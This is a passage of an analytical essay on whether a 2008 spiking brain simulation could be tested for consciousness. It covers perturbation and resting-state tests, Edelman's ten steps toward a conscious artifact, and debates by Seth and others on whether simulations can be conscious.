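Sacha and colleagues computed the index for a simulated brain of 68 regions, connected according to human brain scans. Each region is a mean-field model, a few equations for the average activity of a population of neurons. They applied a 50-millisecond pulse to one region of the right frontal lobe, in 60 runs for each state. In the waking state the response spread widely, and some regions responded late. In simulated sleep and anaesthesia only a few regions responded, mostly soon after the pulse, and the index was significantly lower. However, the same settings represent both xenon and ketamine, because both drugs block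 NMDA receptors, and the resulting fall in the index is correct only for xenon.

Running this test on the 2008 model would take fairly little computing time. Two hundred one-second runs would take 200 minutes on the original cluster, or 200 processor-hours. The later spiking model of a human hemisphere needs about 200 core-hours to simulate ten seconds of activity, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026), so the same test would take about 4,000 core-hours.

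The researcher would have to average the responses over many starting states, as in any pulse test on this network, because the network's sensitivity alone could otherwise produce a high score. Averaging 200 runs reduces activity unrelated to the pulse to about 7 percent of its size in a single run.

The score would also need a baseline for comparison, since it depends on how the researcher divides up the cortex. The changes that Sacha and colleagues made suggest that a modeller could create an unconscious-like state by making the GABA<sub>A</sub> currents last longer and increasing *d*, so that each spike causes more adaptation. The modeller would probably have to change *a* as well. Adaptation fades over 500 milliseconds in Sacha and colleagues' neurons, but over 33 milliseconds at Izhikevich's standard *a* of 0.03 per millisecond, which seems too fast to hold a network in a silent state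 for long. Lowering *a* to 0.002 per millisecond would stretch this to 500 milliseconds.

### Whether activity follows the wiring

Another test uses resting brain activity, without a pulse. In *Signature of consciousness in the dynamics of resting-state brain activity*, Barttfeld, Uhrig and colleagues (2015) scanned three macaques while they were awake and under two doses of propofol. They divided the cortex into 82 regions and calculated how strongly activity in each pair of regions was correlated within a short time window, which they moved through each 20-minute scan. They used an algorithm to sort the resulting patterns into seven types, then ranked the types by how closely they resembled the macaque's anatomical wiring, known from tracer studies.

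| Condition | Time in the most wiring-like pattern | Variation in how common the patterns were that resemblance to the wiring explains |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 16% | 0.1% |
| Moderate sedation | 41% | 93% |
| Deep sedation | 48% | 87% |

In awake monkeys, brain activity moved among many patterns, and those that matched the wiring were no more common than the others. Under propofol, the more closely a pattern matched the wiring, the more common it became, and the two least similar patterns never appeared. Negative correlations almost disappeared, but many positive correlations between distant regions remained.

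Studies of humans support the same conclusion. Demertzi, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2019), in *Human consciousness is supported by dynamic complex patterns of brain signal coordination*, found that patterns of resting brain activity distinguish conscious people from unconscious ones. *Dynamical structure-function correlations provide robust and generalizable signatures of consciousness in humans* (2024) extends the approach to anaesthesia and deep sleep. Sacha and colleagues found that brain activity matched the brain's wiring more closely under propofol and in deep sleep, but not under ketamine. Their simulation reproduced all three results, although it exaggerated the effect of propofol.

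The correlations between distant regions in the 2008 simulated fMRI map are weak evidence of consciousness if such correlations survive propofol. *Brain Map of Intrinsic Functional Flexibility in Anesthetized Monkeys and Awake Humans* notes that the default mode network persists after loss of consciousness in some studies and breaks down in others. The map's negative correlations are more promising evidence because they are typical of waking. Data processing can create negative correlations, as the dispute over the global signal shows. But Barttfeld and colleagues processed all their scans in the same way, so processing can't easily explain why the negative correlations vanished under propofol.

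The model suits this test better than a monkey in one respect, because its wiring is known exactly. A researcher could count the synapses between each pair of regions, simulate 20 minutes of fMRI in both a normal and a sleeplike state, and compare the activity patterns with the synapse counts. This would take about 20 hours of computing per state. It would be safer to use the number of synapses than their strength, and to switch off learning during the test, because the trained strengths reflect past activity and could match the current activity for reasons unrelated to the network's state.

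The outcome probably depends on how strongly the regions influence one another. Barttfeld and colleagues cite simulations in which weak coupling produces a single pattern that follows the wiring, while stronger coupling lets the network move among many patterns. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* links this to the PCI. In one whole-brain model, the coupling strengths that made spontaneous activity most fluid also produced the most complex responses to a stimulus, but the two peaked at different noise levels. Varied activity at rest is therefore a useful clue to the PCI but can't replace it.

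Passing both tests would not establish that the 2008 model is conscious. Sacha and colleagues' simulated brain already behaves like a waking brain on both, yet hardly anyone would call it conscious. It consists of 68 sets of equations, with no individual neurons, senses or memories. Its regions also receive constant external noise, so it passes without having to sustain its own activity. Researchers validated the tests for identifying brain states in humans and monkeys, which are clearly capable of consciousness. Whether a system is capable of consciousness at all is a different question.

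### The ten steps of 2006

Edelman thought a conscious artifact would need far more than the right kind of brain activity. At a meeting in 2006, he told colleagues the time had come to build one and listed ten steps. Jeffrey Krichmar, a researcher at the institute, took notes and published them as *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (Krichmar, 2021). He warns that the explanations of the steps rely on his memory of a meeting 15 years earlier. The last column compares the steps with the 2008 model.

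| Step | What it involves | The 2008 model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reentrant architecture | Two-way connections that link groups of neurons and change with experience | Meets |
| 2. Thalamocortical system | Signals between thalamus and cortex that form a dynamic core | Partly meets: it has the anatomy, but nobody has measured a core |
| 3. Value systems | Signals such as reward, hunger and fear that guide learning | Partly meets: it has simulated dopamine, but no rewards |
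| 4. Phenotype | A flexible body that senses its own position | Lacks |
| 5. Motor control | Choosing actions and checking their results against expectations | Lacks |
| 6. Generalization in learning and memory | Applying what it learned in one task to another | Lacks: its synapses learn, but it has no task |
| 7. Communication | Reporting its state and intentions to another device | Lacks |
| 8. Thought | Probably mental simulation and imagination | Lacks |
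| 9. Language | Reports that express a self with a body | Lacks |
| 10. Kindergarten | A course of experience with a teacher | Lacks: its only experience is random noise |

The model meets one of the ten steps and partly meets two others. This count is generous, since Krichmar thinks nobody has adequately addressed any of the ten. Surprisingly, self-generated activity isn't on the list. Edelman may have considered it part of the thalamocortical system, or he may have come to value it only after seeing it in the model.

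The institute's robots already had bodies and value systems, and Darwin VII learned to pick up "good-tasting" striped blocks and leave the others alone. Edelman apparently meant to combine the two lines of work. He told Friedman his group had built a new computer, about ten inches by three, that was more powerful than the cluster and could fit inside a robot. According to Krichmar, Edelman and several colleagues later began a conscious artifact project and made progress on learning sequences and on mental imagery. In *Biology of Consciousness*, Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) argued that there was enough evidence to consider building such an artifact.

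### Edelman's test by report

Edelman told Kruglinski that the artifact might have to report back in some kind of language before anyone could know that the project had succeeded. Scientists would question it without telling it what they were testing, and would keep changing the test. If its reports matched every change, the scientists could be fairly confident that it was conscious.

Changing the test guards against prepared answers, but it works less well against a system that has learned how people talk about experience and can reply suitably to almost any question. Krichmar thinks Edelman wanted something far beyond natural language processing or passing a Turing test, with reports closely tied to the artifact's body and sense of self. Researchers could make the test harder by using the simulation's records. If the artifact reported seeing a red square, they could check whether the report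 depended on activity in its visual areas, and whether altering that activity changed the report.

The test would also miss some conscious systems. Edelman was confident that dogs are conscious, and they would fail it. In *A theory of consciousness*, recorded in 2005, he explains that people accept one another as conscious because they have similar nervous systems and can compare their experiences in language. With dogs, he relied on similar anatomy and behaviour. The 2008 model can't report anything, so the test can't be applied to it. The only available evidence is its similarity to a brain, and its wiring, neurons and thalamus are approximations.

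### Whether a simulation could be conscious

All this assumes that a machine could be conscious. Edelman believed that one could be, but that it would not be alive. He defined life as the copying of DNA and self-replication under natural selection, neither of which a conscious artifact would need. He said he would feel bad about unplugging one.

Edelman denied that the brain is a computer, arguing that the world is too ambiguous for an algorithm to handle. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 model, which is entirely an algorithm when the noise is off. Edelman might have answered that a simulated brain in a robot has to cope with an unpredictable world, so the program alone doesn't determine what the robot does. That seems right, but a thermostat's behavior also depends on its surroundings.

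Anil Seth, who in *Darwin's neuroscientist* (2014) calls Edelman his mentor, is more doubtful. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A computer's program can be separated from its hardware, but what a neuron does is closely tied to its metabolism. Seth also thinks experience may be based on the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which help keep the body alive. On this view, simulating a brain would not produce experience, just as simulating a storm does not produce rain.

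Edelman and Seth mean different things by life. A mule can't reproduce and is presumably conscious, so Edelman seems right that replication is irrelevant to consciousness. But a mule still has to keep itself alive, which is what matters to Seth. The 2008 network keeps itself active, but it uses no energy of its own and has no body to regulate. If its firing stopped, Izhikevich could restart it from a saved file with nothing lost.

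A less demanding objection is that the model may lack necessary detail. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) discusses Rosa Cao's argument that highly integrated functions place tighter constraints on the underlying physical structure than functions that divide into independent parts. If consciousness is integrated in this way, a model that merges all of a neuron's slow currents into one variable may leave out something essential, whether or not consciousness requires life. (Integrated information theory rules out consciousness in digital simulations altogether.) Farisco and colleagues propose using known brain mechanisms as a benchmark, but they don't insist that an artifact copy the brain, and they allow that a machine might have a different kind of consciousness.

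Seth's argument shares a weakness with Edelman's. Every system known to be conscious is alive, and every conscious brain is active on its own, but neither fact shows that the property is necessary for consciousness. Seth does offer an explanation of why life would matter, whereas Edelman's remark about a brain speaking to itself is closer to a metaphor. But Seth's explanation is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to see how to test it without an artifact that meets the other conditions.
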